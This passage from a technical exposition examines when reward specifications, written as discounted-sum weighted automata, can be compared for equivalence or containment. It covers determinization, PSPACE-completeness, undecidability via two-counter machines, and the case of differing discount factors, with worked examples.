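- After the third a, c(q₁) = 2 + 4 = 6 and c(q₂) = 1. The reward is 1. The gap of q₁ would be 2 × 5 = 10, which is above 8, so the new gaps are (∞, 0).

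From then on, every a has reward 1. The totals after one, two and three steps are 4, 4 + 3/2 = 5.5 and 5.5 + 1/4 = 5.75. The original automaton has four runs on a, a, a, worth 7, 7.25, 6.75 and 5.75, and the lowest matches the three-step total.

Now add a letter b with factor 3, which leaves either state unchanged and has weight 1. From the gaps (0, 2), b gives c(q₁) = 1 and c(q₂) = 3, so the reward is 1 and the gap of q₂ grows to 3 × 2 = 6. The complete deterministic automaton is:

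| Gaps of q₁ and q₂ | Reward for a | Next gaps | Reward for b | Next gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ∞) | 4 | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, ∞) |
| (0, 2) | 3 | (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 6) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (∞, 0) | 1 | (6, 0) |
| (0, 6) | 4 | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, ∞) |
| (6, 0) | 1 | (∞, 0) | 1 | (∞, 0) |
| (∞, 0) | 1 | (∞, 0) | 1 | (∞, 0) |

The bound allows (2 × 4 × 1 + 2)² = 100 states, but only six are reachable. Three would be enough, because the rows for (0, ∞) and (0, 6) are identical, and every step from (2, 0), (6, 0) or (∞, 0) has reward 1 forever. The simplified automaton makes it easy to see that an a usually earns 4, but an a straight after another a earns 3, and every step after that earns 1. This would be hard to see from the original automaton.

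### How large the deterministic version can get

Boker and Henzinger prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in general. One of their examples corresponds to the rule "when the task ends, give −1 if the action 20 steps before the last one was a". An ambiguous automaton needs only 23 states, since it can start a separate run at each a and count the steps from there. A deterministic automaton has to store which of the recent actions were a, because the task could end at any step, and this takes at least 2²⁰ (about a million) states.

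Large weights can have the same effect, even with very few states. Suppose λ = 2, each letter is one of the numbers −1,000,000, −1, 0 and 1, and the score is the discounted sum of the letters or 0, whichever is lower. Three states are enough for an ambiguous automaton, which has one run that computes the discounted sum and another that always gives 0. But while the sum is above 0, a later −1,000,000 could bring it below, so a deterministic automaton has to store the sum's exact distance from 0. It needs at least 999,998 states by Boker and Henzinger's bound. In the worst case, rewards with six significant digits therefore take much more computation to compare than rewards with two.

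### Every usable discount rule is a transducer

Determinization also explains why the usable discount rules are exactly those that a transducer can produce. We can attach any weights to a transducer's transitions to get an automaton with the transducer's discount rule. Conversely, we can make a tidy automaton deterministic and erase its weights, which leaves a finite machine that outputs the discount factor at each step. This machine only needs to store which states the runs have reached, not the gaps, so a tidy automaton with n states has a transducer with at most 2ⁿ − 1 states.

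Many natural discount rules need a transducer with very few states. In the 2021 version of their paper, Boker and Hefetz mention used cars, which lose value quickly in the first year, a little more slowly in the next couple of years, and much more slowly after that. A rule with factor 4 at the first step, 3 at the next two and 2 from then on follows this pattern, and its transducer has four states. Checking that a specification follows a given transducer takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

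Every tidy automaton has a deterministic equivalent, so ambiguity under a shared discount rule makes some reward specifications shorter to write but doesn't make any new ones possible.

### Combining specifications

Boker and Hefetz also show that specifications with the same discount rule can be combined without leaving the class. The cost depends on the operation:

| Result | Possible use | Size |
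|---|---|---|
| Lower of A and B | Scoring by the stricter of two rulebooks | Linear |
| A + B | Adding a safety penalty to a task reward | Quadratic |
| Higher of A and B | Scoring by the more lenient rulebook | Exponential |
| A − B | Measuring how far apart two specifications are | Exponential |

The union of A and B computes the lower of their two values, because its lowest run is the lowest run across both automata. For the sum, we run A and B side by side and add their weights.

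The other two operations need a sign reversal, so we have to make an ambiguous automaton deterministic first. Boker and Hefetz prove that no other method can avoid exponential growth in general, because for every n there is an automaton A with n states for which any automaton for −A with the same constant discount factor, even an ambiguous one, needs on the order of 2ⁿ states.

The higher of A and B is minus the lower of −A and −B, so computing it takes two rounds of determinization, but the resulting size is singly rather than doubly exponential. After the first round, each trajectory has only two runs, one from each automaton, so the second round needs to store only their two current states and the gap between them.

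For A − B, only B has to be deterministic. If it already is, solving the one-player game from the previous section determines in polynomial time whether A is ever below B. Checking whether B is ever below A requires determinizing A. It makes sense to run the polynomial-time check first, because if A is ever below B, the specifications are not equivalent and the second check is unnecessary.

### Comparing without building the whole automaton

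One way to check equivalence is to make both specifications, A and B, deterministic and run the propagation test from the previous section, but this can require storing an exponentially large automaton. Boker and Hefetz avoid storing it by applying the gap construction to the union of A and B and keeping only the current list of gaps, which records how far each state of A and each state of B is from the lowest run of either. The algorithm extends a trajectory one letter at a time, searching for a witness that disproves equivalence.

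| Claim | Witness on finite trajectories | Witness on infinite trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| A(w) ≥ B(w) for every w | Some state of A has gap 0, and every state of B has a gap above 0 | Some state of A has gap 0, and every state of B has gap ∞ |
| A(w) > B(w) for every w | Some state of A has gap 0 | The same list occurs twice, with a finite gap for some state of A |

On finite trajectories, the witness is the prefix itself. On infinite trajectories, a prefix that disproves A(w) ≥ B(w) can be continued in any way, because B's value stays above A's whatever follows. For the strict comparison A(w) > B(w), the witness is a path into a loop. The list of gaps is the same after every round of the loop, but the product of discount factors keeps growing, so the actual distance between A and the lowest total shrinks to 0. Repeating the loop forever therefore gives a trajectory with A(w) ≤ B(w).

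Checking both directions gives a criterion for equivalence. A and B are equal on all finite trajectories exactly when every reachable list has a gap of 0 for some state of A and for some state of B. They are equal on all infinite trajectories exactly when every reachable list has a finite gap for some state of A and for some state of B.

The earlier pair that agrees only on infinite trajectories is an example. With λ = 2, A gives 1 at every step, while B gives 2 at the first step and 0 afterwards. After one step, A is lower and B has a gap of 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. At the next step, A has 0 + 1 = 1 and B has 2 + 0 = 2, so B's gap is again 2, and it stays there forever. The two disagree on every finite trajectory because the gap is never 0. They agree on the infinite one because it never becomes ∞.

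The one-letter automaton from the earlier example has deterministic rewards 4, 3, 1, 1, …, while a mistaken version gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, …. The gap between them is 0 after two steps and 2 after three, so a, a, a is already a finite witness, with values 5.75 and 6. The gap then doubles to 4, 8 and 16. After six steps it exceeds the cut-off of 8 and becomes ∞, which proves that the infinite totals differ too.

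Gaps between two deterministic specifications equal the constants of the propagation test, up to sign. But with ambiguity, the same state of A can have different gaps after different prefixes even when the specifications agree, because another run may be the lowest one.

The same arithmetic can compare a total with a fixed number. In *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) set the initial gap to a threshold t and replace the gap g with λ(g − r) after each reward r, where λ is the discount factor. With λ = 2, t = 6 and rewards 4, 3, 1, 1, …, the gap goes from 6 to 4 and then stays at 2, so the total is exactly 6. If the gap leaves the range of what later rewards can add up to, the total will stay on one side of the threshold. Bertrand and colleagues use this to build an automaton that sorts reward sequences into several value ranges, and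 its number of states grows linearly with the number of ranges. The method works for every rational threshold only if the discount factor is a whole number. Designers who only care whether a trajectory is rated poor, acceptable or good could compare these ratings instead of exact values.

### Why the problem is PSPACE-complete

There may be exponentially many lists of gaps, but storing one takes only polynomial memory. By Savitch's theorem, a search that needs polynomial memory along each path can be reorganised to need polynomial memory overall, so equivalence is in PSPACE.

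To show that it is also among the hardest problems in PSPACE, Boker and Hefetz start from ordinary finite automata, which accept or reject a finite sequence of letters. A nondeterministic one accepts if at least one of its runs ends in an accepting state. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts every sequence is a well-known PSPACE-complete problem, called universality. They turn the automaton into a reward specification with λ = 2 and these weights, treating the start as an accepting state:

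| Transition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Accepting to accepting | 0 |
| Accepting to rejecting | 1/2 |
| Rejecting to rejecting | −1/2 |
| Rejecting to accepting | −1 |

After n steps, a run has total 0 if it is in an accepting state and 1/2ⁿ if it is in a rejecting one. For instance, if a run is in a rejecting state after n steps and moves to an accepting one on the next step, it gets −1 divided by 2ⁿ, which brings its total from 1/2ⁿ to 0. The lowest total over all runs is therefore 0 if the automaton accepts the sequence and 1/2ⁿ if it doesn't. So the specification is equivalent to one that always gives 0 if and only if the original automaton accepts every sequence. A polynomial-time algorithm for equivalence would therefore also solve universality in polynomial time.

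On infinite trajectories, 1/2ⁿ would tend to 0 and hide the difference. Boker and Hefetz add an "end" letter, after which all rewards are 0, so that the total stays at its last value.

The reduction uses the simplest possible discounting, four small weights, and a trivially deterministic second specification. The difficulty therefore comes from ambiguity alone, and agreeing on a simpler discount rule wouldn't make the problem easier.

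### Running the check

PSPACE describes the worst case, and a check that needs little memory can still take a very long time. Suppose A and B have 50 states in total, with T = 100 and rewards in tenths, so d = 10. Each gap has at most 2,002 possible values and fits in 11 bits, so a whole list fits in 550 bits, but there are about 10¹⁶⁵ possible lists, too many for any computer to visit.

In practice, storing the visited lists and exploring only new ones is more sensible. This gives up the small memory bound, but the search ends as soon as it finds a witness or runs out of new lists. The earlier example needed only six of 100 possible lists. Specifications that differ early are usually quick to tell apart, but confirming that two are equal requires exploring every reachable list. Searching shorter trajectories first also finds the shortest finite witness, which is the easiest for designers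 to inspect.

The 2021 algorithm by Boker and Hefetz stores less at each step. To find a trajectory on which A is below B, it follows a single run of A, because one run below B is enough. It stores that run's current state, a list of gaps for B alone, and the scaled difference between the two totals. If the difference becomes too large to make up, the algorithm abandons the run.

The memory bound also depends on how the rewards are written. Boker and Hefetz assume that all rewards have the same denominator. Without this assumption, the gaps can become exponentially long, and the memory bound rises from polynomial to exponential. Rewards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 already need a common denominator of 210, and each new prime denominator multiplies it further. Rounding every reward to hundredths before the comparison keeps the common denominator d at 100 or less, but changes the specifications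 slightly.

If small differences don't matter and there are few letters, a much simpler check is to compare the two specifications on every prefix of length ten. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the steps after the tenth change each total by at most 1/512, as noted earlier. With two letters there are only 1,024 such prefixes, and the gap procedure quickly computes both values on each. If the largest difference is δ, then A and B differ by at most δ + 1/256 on every infinite trajectory. This bound can serve as the ε in the previous section's guarantee, so an agent optimal for one specification loses at most 2δ + 1/128 under the other. With ten letters there would be ten billion prefixes, so the method doesn't scale to large sets of actions.

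The approximate check ignores the kind of difference that makes the reduction hard. If the shortest sequence that the finite automaton rejects has 30 letters, the two specifications differ by at most 1/2³⁰, or about one billionth. An exact check has to find that sequence, even though the difference would hardly affect an agent's choices at the start of an episode.

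## Ambiguous specifications with unrestricted discounting

The gap procedure works only if, at each step, all runs have the same discount factor. Suppose instead that we can't tell from a robot's log whether a stop was brief, with a factor of 2, or long, with a factor of 3. The reward for the stop is 0 under the brief reading and 1 under the long reading. Later rewards are the same under both readings, and their total value measured from the next step is X. The trajectory's value is then the lower of X/2 and 1 + X/3. The brief reading gives the lower total when X is 4 (2, against about 2.33), but the long reading does when X is 12 (5, against 6).

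The least favourable reading can therefore change even though the two readings agree about everything after the stop. This can't happen in a tidy automaton, where equal rewards never change which of two runs is lower. After n such stops, the discounting along the two runs can differ by a factor of (3/2)ⁿ, so a finite list of gaps is no longer enough. Boker and Hefetz prove that no other algorithm works either, because equivalence is undecidable if runs on the same trajectory may have different discount factors, even if all the factors are whole numbers.

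### Specifications with no deterministic version

Every tidy specification has a deterministic equivalent, but some of these less restricted ones don't. Boker and Hefetz give an example with three letters, a, b and c, and two initial states. The only ambiguity is where a run starts:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Each a | Reward 1/2, factor 2 | Reward 2/3, factor 3 |
| Value of b forever | 1/2 | 2 |
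| Value of c forever | 2 | 4/3 |

After n a's, the two runs have totals 1 − 1/2ⁿ and 1 − 1/3ⁿ. If b follows forever, the first run has the lower total, 1 − 1/2ⁿ + (1/2)/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If c follows forever, the second run has the lower total, 1 − 1/3ⁿ + (4/3)/3ⁿ = 1 + 1/3ⁿ⁺¹.

Suppose a deterministic automaton with whole-number factors gave the same values. After n a's it is in some state, and the product of its factors so far is a whole number Π. Let W be the value of c forever minus the value of b forever, measured from that state. The difference between the two complete trajectories is W/Π, so

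W/Π = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3ⁿ⁺¹, and therefore Π = W·6ⁿ⁺¹/(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 3ⁿ⁺¹).

2ⁿ⁺¹ + 3ⁿ⁺¹ is 13 for n = 1, 35 for n = 2 and 97 for n = 3. It is never divisible by 2 or 3, so it has no common factor with 6ⁿ⁺¹. For Π to be whole, 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 3ⁿ⁺¹ must therefore divide the numerator of W. But W depends only on the state, so it has finitely many possible values, none of them 0. Since 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 3ⁿ⁺¹ grows without limit, it eventually becomes too large to divide any of their numerators, which is a contradiction.

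Automata that add up their weights without discounting don't always have deterministic equivalents either, but *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (2025) proves that an algorithm can tell which ones do.

### Sums and maxima

Combining specifications also becomes harder. The union of two specifications still gives the lower of their values, but Boker and Hefetz show that there may be no specification that gives the sum or the higher value, even if both specifications are deterministic and each has a single constant discount factor.

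In their example, the trajectory is n a's followed by b forever. The first specification gives it 1/2ⁿ if n is odd and 0 if n is even. The second gives it 1/3ⁿ if n is even and 0 if n is odd. One of the two values is always 0, so their sum and maximum are both 1/2ⁿ for odd n and 1/3ⁿ for even n.

Suppose some specification with whole-number factors, ambiguous or not, gave these values. For each even n, take its lowest run and let Π be the product of the factors on the first n steps. There are finitely many states, so for infinitely many even n this run is in the same state q after n steps. Two facts about Π then conflict:

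- One more a makes the number of a's odd, so the value must rise from 1/3ⁿ to 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Whatever follows q counts only 1/Π as much as it would from the start, so a rise of this size is possible only if Π is at most a constant times 2ⁿ.
- The total is exactly 1/3ⁿ, and it is also a fraction whose denominator is a constant times Π. So Π must be at least 3ⁿ divided by a constant.

They can't both be true for large n. It may therefore be impossible to combine a task reward and a safety penalty with different discounting in one specification, even though each can be specified separately.

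The choice between scoring by the least and the most favourable run also matters more here. With the least favourable run, some automaton computes the minimum of the two sign-reversed specifications, but no automaton computes the negative of that minimum, which is the maximum of the two original specifications. A designer who scores by the most favourable run can express this maximum.

### Two-counter machines

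Boker and Hefetz show that no algorithm can compare these specifications, because it would also solve a problem already known to be undecidable. The lack of a deterministic version isn't enough to prove this, since another method might not need one.

This problem concerns two-counter machines, which are very simple computer programs. Such a machine has two counters, x and y, which start at 0 and can hold any whole number from 0 upwards. Its program is a numbered list of commands, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, jumps to another line, jumps to one of two lines depending on whether a counter is 0, or halts. Boker and Hefetz use this example, with the halt command on line 6:

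1. Add 1 to x.
2. Add 1 to x.
3. If x = 0, go to line 3; otherwise go to line 4.
4. Subtract 1 from x.
5. If x = 0, go to line 6; otherwise go to line 3.
6. Halt.

Line 3 prevents the machine from subtracting from an empty counter. If x were 0, the machine would stay on that line forever. Every subtraction has a test like this before it.

Marvin Minsky proved that these simple machines can simulate any computer program. One counter can hold several numbers at once, as the exponents of different primes. For example, 24 = 2³ × 3¹ stores the numbers 3 and 1. To add 1 to the first stored number, the machine doubles the counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to the other counter. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, none can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts. No algorithm can decide whether the machine halts with both counters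 at 0 either, because we can add commands that empty the counters before every halt.

Boker and Hefetz treat the machine's commands as the letters of a trajectory. The letter for a test also records its result, such as "x > 0, go to line 4". The example machine's complete record has nine letters: two additions, "x > 0, go to 4", a subtraction, "x > 0, go to 3", "x > 0, go to 4", a subtraction, "x = 0, go to 6" and "halt". They build two specifications, A and B, such that B is above A exactly on the correct records of a machine that halts with both counters at 0. B is therefore above A on some trajectory if and only if the machine halts in this way.

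### Rewards that count

A finite automaton can't store a counter that grows without limit, so the total reward has to encode the count. Without discounting, each addition can earn a reward of 1 and each subtraction a reward of −1. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman use this encoding in *What’s Decidable About Weighted Automata?* to prove that comparing undiscounted automata is undecidable, even if all weights are −1, 0 or 1. With discounting, the same rewards don't cancel. If λ = 2, an addition at the first step and a subtraction ten steps later leave a total of 1 − 1/1024 instead of 0.

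The solution is to pay (λ − 1)/λ at a step with factor λ. For any sequence of factors λ₁, λ₂, …, λₘ, the total is then

1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂…λₘ).

To see why, let P be the product of the factors before some step, and suppose the total so far is 1 − 1/P. This is true at the start, where P = 1 and the total is 0. If the next step has factor λ, its reward is 1 − 1/λ. Discounting divides this by P, so the step adds 1/P − 1/(Pλ). The new total is 1 − 1/(Pλ), which has the same form. Each step therefore divides the remaining distance to 1 by its factor.

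The total doesn't depend on the order of the factors, because their product doesn't. With factors 5 and then 4, the rewards are 4/5 and 3/4, and the total is 0.8 + 0.75/5 = 0.95. With 4 and then 5, the total is 0.75 + 0.8/4 = 0.95. An addition at the start of a long trajectory therefore has the same effect on the product as one near the end.

These rewards are also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. This is why they give every infinite trajectory a value of exactly 1, and why the count affects a trajectory's value only if the rewards stop at some point.

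Specification A has these rewards and the discount factors in the second column below. The other columns give the discount factors that parts of B use for the same commands.

| Command | Factor in A | Swapped factor | Factor for finding extra subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to x | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Subtract 1 from x | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Add 1 to y | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| Subtract 1 from y | 6 | 7 | 3 |
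| Any jump | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In each column, the two factors for x multiply to 20 and the two for y multiply to 42. Equal numbers of additions and subtractions therefore give the same product in every column, while any imbalance makes the products differ between columns. For example, two additions and one subtraction of x give A a total of 1 − 1/(5·5·4) = 0.99. With the swapped factors, the total is only 1 − 1/(4·4·5) = 0.9875, which shows that x was not back at 0.

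Two runs on the same trajectory can use different columns only because the discounting is unrestricted. In a tidy automaton, all runs on a given trajectory must use the same column.

### The checkers

Specification B consists of eight small automata, which Boker and Hefetz call checkers. Each detects one kind of error. B's value is the lowest among all their runs, so it is below A's value whenever any one checker's value is.

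The "halt" command has factor 15 in A and 16 in the checkers that reach it normally, again with reward (λ − 1)/λ. This makes B slightly higher than A when there is no error. For example, for one addition and one subtraction of x followed by "halt", A gives 1 − 1/300 and the swapped factors give a higher value, 1 − 1/320. For two additions and one subtraction, A gives 1 − 1/1500 and the swapped factors give a lower value, 1 − 1/1280. The larger factor at "halt" multiplies the product by only 16/15, while any imbalance reduces it by a factor of at least 7/6, so the change at "halt" can't offset an error.

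Two checkers detect counters that don't end at 0. The first uses the swapped factors throughout, so each extra addition to x multiplies the product by 4/5, and each extra addition to y multiplies it by 6/7. An extra subtraction has the opposite effect and could hide an extra addition to the other counter. The second checker prevents this by using the last column of the table for one counter at a time. In that column, each extra subtraction from x or y halves the product.

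Another checker detects commands in the wrong order. It follows the machine's program but ignores the counter values. It uses A's factors until a letter appears that can't come next, and from then on it gives zero reward. A continues to give positive rewards, so A's value ends up higher.

**Records that never reach "halt".** On a finite trajectory, a further checker has one run for each possible last step, which gives reward 0 at that step, where A gives a positive reward. If the trajectory ends there, the run's total is below A's. If it continues, the run gives reward 2 at the next step, which brings its total to exactly 1. A's total on a finite trajectory is always below 1, so a run that picks too early a last step never lowers B's value.

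A record could falsely claim "x = 0" when x is 2, then subtract 2 later so that the totals balance by the end. Using one column throughout can't reveal this. The checker for such claims has one run for each claim that x is 0, using swapped factors up to that claim and A's factors afterwards. If x is k at the claim, the record has k more additions than subtractions before it, so the product is multiplied by (4/5)ᵏ. For k = 2, this factor is 0.64, or about 0.68 after the bonus at "halt", so the run is below A. For k = 0, the product doesn't change, and the bonus puts the run above A.

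**False claims that a counter is positive.** This case is more difficult, because the checker must have a lower value at 0 than at every positive number. Its run uses the swapped factor for the first addition of x, A's factors until one of the claims that x is positive, and swapped factors again from then on. If x was k at the claim and is 0 at the end, there are k more subtractions than additions after the claim. The product therefore changes by

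(4/5)·(5/4)ᵏ = (5/4)ᵏ⁻¹.

This is less than 1 only for k = 0. If x has never been above 0, there is no first addition to swap, and the rewards stop at the false claim. A run that makes the first swap but never the second ends with a reward of 1 at "halt", which again brings its total to exactly 1.

Each combination of counter and type of false claim has its own checker. These checkers rely on the counter ending at 0, which is safe because the first two checkers detect any record where it doesn't.

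On a correct record that ends with both counters at 0, every run of every checker has a value above A(w). On any other finite trajectory, at least one run has a value below A(w). So B(w) > A(w) for some w if and only if the machine halts with both counters at 0. An algorithm that decides whether B(w) ≤ A(w) for every w would therefore solve the halting problem.

### What exactly is undecidable

Boker and Hefetz first published this reduction in their 2023 conference paper, and the 2025 version has the same results:

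| Question, with whole-number factors | Finite trajectories | Infinite trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Is B(w) ≤ A(w) for every w, with A deterministic? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Is B(w) < A(w) for every w, with A deterministic? | Undecidable | Open |
| Do two ambiguous specifications have the same value for every w? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

On finite trajectories, A and B never tie, so the first two questions have the same answer. On infinite trajectories they can tie, because an endless record with no detectable error is worth 1 under both. The checker for a missing "halt" is then unnecessary, since a record without "halt" can't put B above A. The proof still works for the first question, because B is above A only on a correct record that halts. But a tie makes the answer to the second question "no" whether or not the machine halts, so the proof doesn't apply to that question.

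Let C be A and B side by side, so that C(w) is the lower of A(w) and B(w). Then C and B are equivalent exactly when B(w) ≤ A(w) for every w, because if B(w) > A(w) for some w, then C(w) = A(w) is below B(w). An algorithm for equivalence could therefore decide containment by comparing C with B.

Both C and B are ambiguous, so this argument doesn't prove that equivalence between an ambiguous specification and a deterministic one is undecidable, although Boker and Hefetz also list that problem as undecidable in the introduction to the 2023 paper. The distinction could matter, because Almagor and colleagues show that for undiscounted automata it is undecidable whether an ambiguous automaton's value is always at or below a deterministic one's, while equality between the two is decidable and PSPACE-complete.

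The containment result also covers only one direction. The reduction doesn't settle whether an algorithm can check that an ambiguous specification is always at or above a deterministic one.

The problem remains undecidable even with simpler numbers, because the construction needs only ten discount factors, none larger than 16, and multiplying every reward by 1,680 makes all the rewards whole numbers too. Requiring both specifications to be deterministic removes the ambiguity, but if their discount rules differ, it is undecidable even whether they ever tie on a finite trajectory.

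### What designers can still check

No single procedure works for every pair of specifications, but many pairs are easy to check. If both specifications are tidy and have the same discount rule, the gap procedure applies. Two specifications are also equivalent if they have the same runs under different state names. More generally, A and B are equivalent if every run of each has a counterpart in the other, on the same trajectory, with a value at least as low. Someone who rewrites a specification in small steps can often prove that each step meets this condition.

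If two specifications are not equivalent, a search can always show it. For finite trajectories, we list them in order of length, compute both specifications' values for each, and stop at the first difference. Each computation is finite because a finite trajectory has finitely many runs.

To compare A and B on infinite trajectories, we compare their values on finite prefixes and bound the effect of the remaining steps. If m is the largest absolute value of any reward in either specification, and all discount factors are at least 2, the steps after the first n change each value by at most m/2ⁿ⁻¹. If the values after n steps differ by more than twice this bound, A and B therefore differ on every infinite continuation. Conversely, if A and B differ on some infinite trajectory, a long enough prefix will show a difference this large, because the bound shrinks towards 0 while the difference approaches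 a nonzero limit.

If the specifications are equivalent, however, the search never ends, and we cannot compute in advance when to stop it. With a computable upper limit on the length of the shortest counterexample, we could decide equivalence by searching up to that length. In the tidy case, the number of possible gap lists provides such a limit. Here, the first disagreement appears only when the machine halts, which may take an extremely long time even if its program is short.

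The question becomes decidable again if episodes have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many trajectories to compare. It also becomes decidable if a small difference is acceptable. The earlier check on all prefixes of a fixed length still works in that case, because its error bound doesn't require different runs to have the same discount factors.

Such a tolerance would hide the difference between the pairs in the proof, as in the earlier reduction from universality. Every command before "halt" has a factor of at least 4 in A, so if the machine halts after 20 such commands, C and B differ by less than 1/4²⁰, or about one trillionth.

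## Two specifications that discount differently

Two specifications can each have orderly discounting and still discount the future differently. One may use γ = 0.99 and the other γ = 0.95, or one may discount by elapsed time and the other by the type of action. The same step then has a different weight in each, so the difference between their values is not a single discounted sum. We therefore can't subtract one specification from the other and solve a game on the result.

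### One constant factor in each specification

Boker and Hefetz (2023) solve the case where each specification has its own constant discount factor. Suppose specification A divides later rewards by α at each step and specification B divides them by a larger number β. B's rewards shrink faster, so only A's rewards matter for the comparison far enough into a trajectory.

The algorithm looks for the smallest value of A(w) − B(w). If it is negative, A is not contained in B. From each state of A, some transitions begin a continuation with the lowest possible total, and Boker and Hefetz call these preferred. Let m be the smallest amount by which any other transition raises the lowest total still available. Let M be the largest difference between two continuations from the same state of B. At step n, a transition that is not preferred raises A's total by at least m/αⁿ, and the most it can gain in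 return is M/βⁿ more for B. Let k be the first level with

M/βᵏ < m/αᵏ.

From level k onwards, leaving the preferred transitions can never lower A(w) − B(w). (If m doesn't exist or M is 0, one of the specifications gives every infinite trajectory the same value, and the problem is easy.) The algorithm therefore has three steps:

1. Consider all prefixes of length k.
2. After each prefix, allow only A's preferred transitions, which all lead to the same total for A.
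3. Among the remaining continuations, choose the one with the highest total for B.

The last two steps are one-player games like those for a shared discount rule. If A has the larger factor instead, the order changes, and after level k the trajectory must first maximize B's total and then minimize A's.

For example, let A give 1 for a and 0 for b, with factor 2, and let B give 4 for a and 0 for b, with factor 3. Choosing a rather than b at step i, counting from zero, changes A − B by 1/2ⁱ − 4/3ⁱ. This is negative for the first four steps and positive from then on. A − B is therefore smallest for a, a, a, a, b, b, …, which is worth 1.875 under A and about 5.93 under B. In the algorithm's terms, m = 1 and M = 4 + 4/3 + 4/9 + … = 6, so k, the first level at which (3/2)ᵏ exceeds 6, is 5, one more than necessary. The opposite trajectory, b, b, b, b, a, a, …, is worth 0.125 under A and about 0.074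 under B, so neither specification is contained in the other.

### How deep the search goes

The depth depends on the ratio β/α and on M/m. With γ = 0.99 for A and γ = 0.95 for B, β/α is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. If the largest difference M is 100 times the smallest penalty m, we need 1.042ᵏ > 100, which gives k = 112. Other pairs of factors give very different depths for the same M/m:

| γ in A | γ in B | β/α | Levels |
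|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.042 | 112 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.010 | 454 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 1.001 | 4,557 |

M/m matters less because the depth grows only with its logarithm. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, raising M/m from 100 to a million triples the depth, to 335 levels.

With two actions there are 2¹¹² prefixes of length 112, or about 5 × 10³³, which is too many to list. Boker and Hefetz avoid storing them by guessing a single prefix one letter at a time, which needs only polynomial memory. For this bound they measure a discount factor by the size of its numerator rather than its number of digits, because two factors with many digits can be so close that k becomes exponential.

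The search doesn't have to visit the prefixes, because a step at level i contributes A's reward divided by αⁱ minus B's reward divided by βⁱ, whatever happened before it. (This shortcut is derived from the paper's algorithm, but the paper doesn't claim it.) We can start from the best endings at level k and work backwards, storing the smallest achievable difference for each pair of states at each level. For the earlier product with 6,000 transitions, 112 passes take about 670,000 updates. With 0.99 and 0.989, it would take about 27 million, which is still quick.

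### Which pairs the algorithm covers

Boker and Hefetz prove that the algorithm works if A is ambiguous and B is deterministic, for any rational discount factors above 1, on both finite and infinite trajectories. The algorithm decides whether A is always at or above B, and whether A is always strictly above B.

It doesn't decide whether a deterministic specification is always at or above an ambiguous one. To decide that, Step 3 would have to find the trajectory whose lowest run is as high as possible, but the game finds only the highest run.

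Equality requires the inequality to hold in both directions. The paper's abstract lists equality among the decidable questions, but its theorem covers only the two inequalities. The following derivation covers equality for infinite trajectories. If the smallest value of A(w) − B(w) is not 0, A and B are not equal. If it is 0, a run of A is called tight when its value equals B's value on the same trajectory. The tight runs are exactly the optimal ones, which reach level k along a path with the smallest possible difference and then use only transitions that are optimal in steps 2 and 3. A finite automaton can follow exactly these runs. A and B are therefore equal if and only if this automaton has a run on every trajectory, which an algorithm can check.

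If both specifications are ambiguous and their factors are whole numbers, Boker and Hefetz first make them deterministic. This can increase both the number of states and k exponentially, so the comparison may need exponential memory.

The algorithm's proof also shows that specifications with different constant factors are rarely equal. Suppose two such deterministic specifications are equal on all infinite trajectories. Then A(w) − B(w) is 0 for every trajectory w, so every trajectory attains the smallest difference and must use only preferred transitions of A from level k onwards. Preferred transitions all lead to the same total, so nothing the agent does after the first k steps can affect the value. If a task goes on indefinitely, a designer who changes γ from 0.95 to 0.99 can't compensate by adjusting the rewards unless only the opening steps matter.

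### Two different discount rules

When the factors depend on the trajectory, the argument about level k can fail. Suppose A has factor 2 for a and 3 for b, while B has factor 3 for a and 2 for b. After x a's and y b's, B has discounted the future (3/2)ˣ⁻ʸ times as much as A. This ratio can rise, fall and return to 1 any number of times, so there may be no level after which one specification's rewards stop mattering. The ratio also acts as a counter, the feature that made unrestricted discounting undecidable.

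In 2025, Boker and Hefetz left open whether containment is decidable for two tidy specifications with different discount rules. They expected the question to need more involved techniques, and no answer seems to have appeared since.

The argument for constant factors still works if both specifications are deterministic and B's factor is larger than A's on every transition of the product, because the ratio is then multiplied by at least some fixed number greater than 1 at every step. For example, suppose A's factors for a and b are 2 and 3, and B's are 4 and 5. The ratio is multiplied by at least 5/3 per step, so ten levels are enough when M/m = 100.

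Equality turns out to be much easier than containment.

### Equality as linear algebra

The following derivation shows that equality between two deterministic specifications is decidable in polynomial time, whatever their discount rules and for any rational factors above 1. To update A's running total, we need to know A's current state and the product ρ of the factors so far. We can store all of this in a list of numbers. There is one entry for each state of A, equal to 1/ρ for the current state and 0 for the others, and one more entry for the total. When A reads a letter with reward w and factor λ:

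- w times the current state's entry goes into the total;
- the current state's entry moves to the next state, divided by λ.

Each letter therefore multiplies the list by a fixed matrix. Such a machine is a weighted automaton over the rational numbers, with ordinary addition and multiplication. To compare A and B, we put their state entries in one list and replace the two totals with a single entry, A's total minus B's. If A has 20 states and B has 30, the list has 51 entries.

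The number of possible lists is infinite, but at most 51 of them can be linearly independent. So we store the initial list, compute its successor for each letter, and store a successor only if it is not a linear combination of the lists already stored. We do the same for every stored list until no new ones are added. Since reading a letter is a linear operation, every reachable list is a linear combination of the stored ones. If the difference entry is 0 in all stored lists, it is 0 after every prefix, and the specifications are equal on all finite trajectories. If it is nonzero in one of them, the prefix that produced that list is a counterexample.

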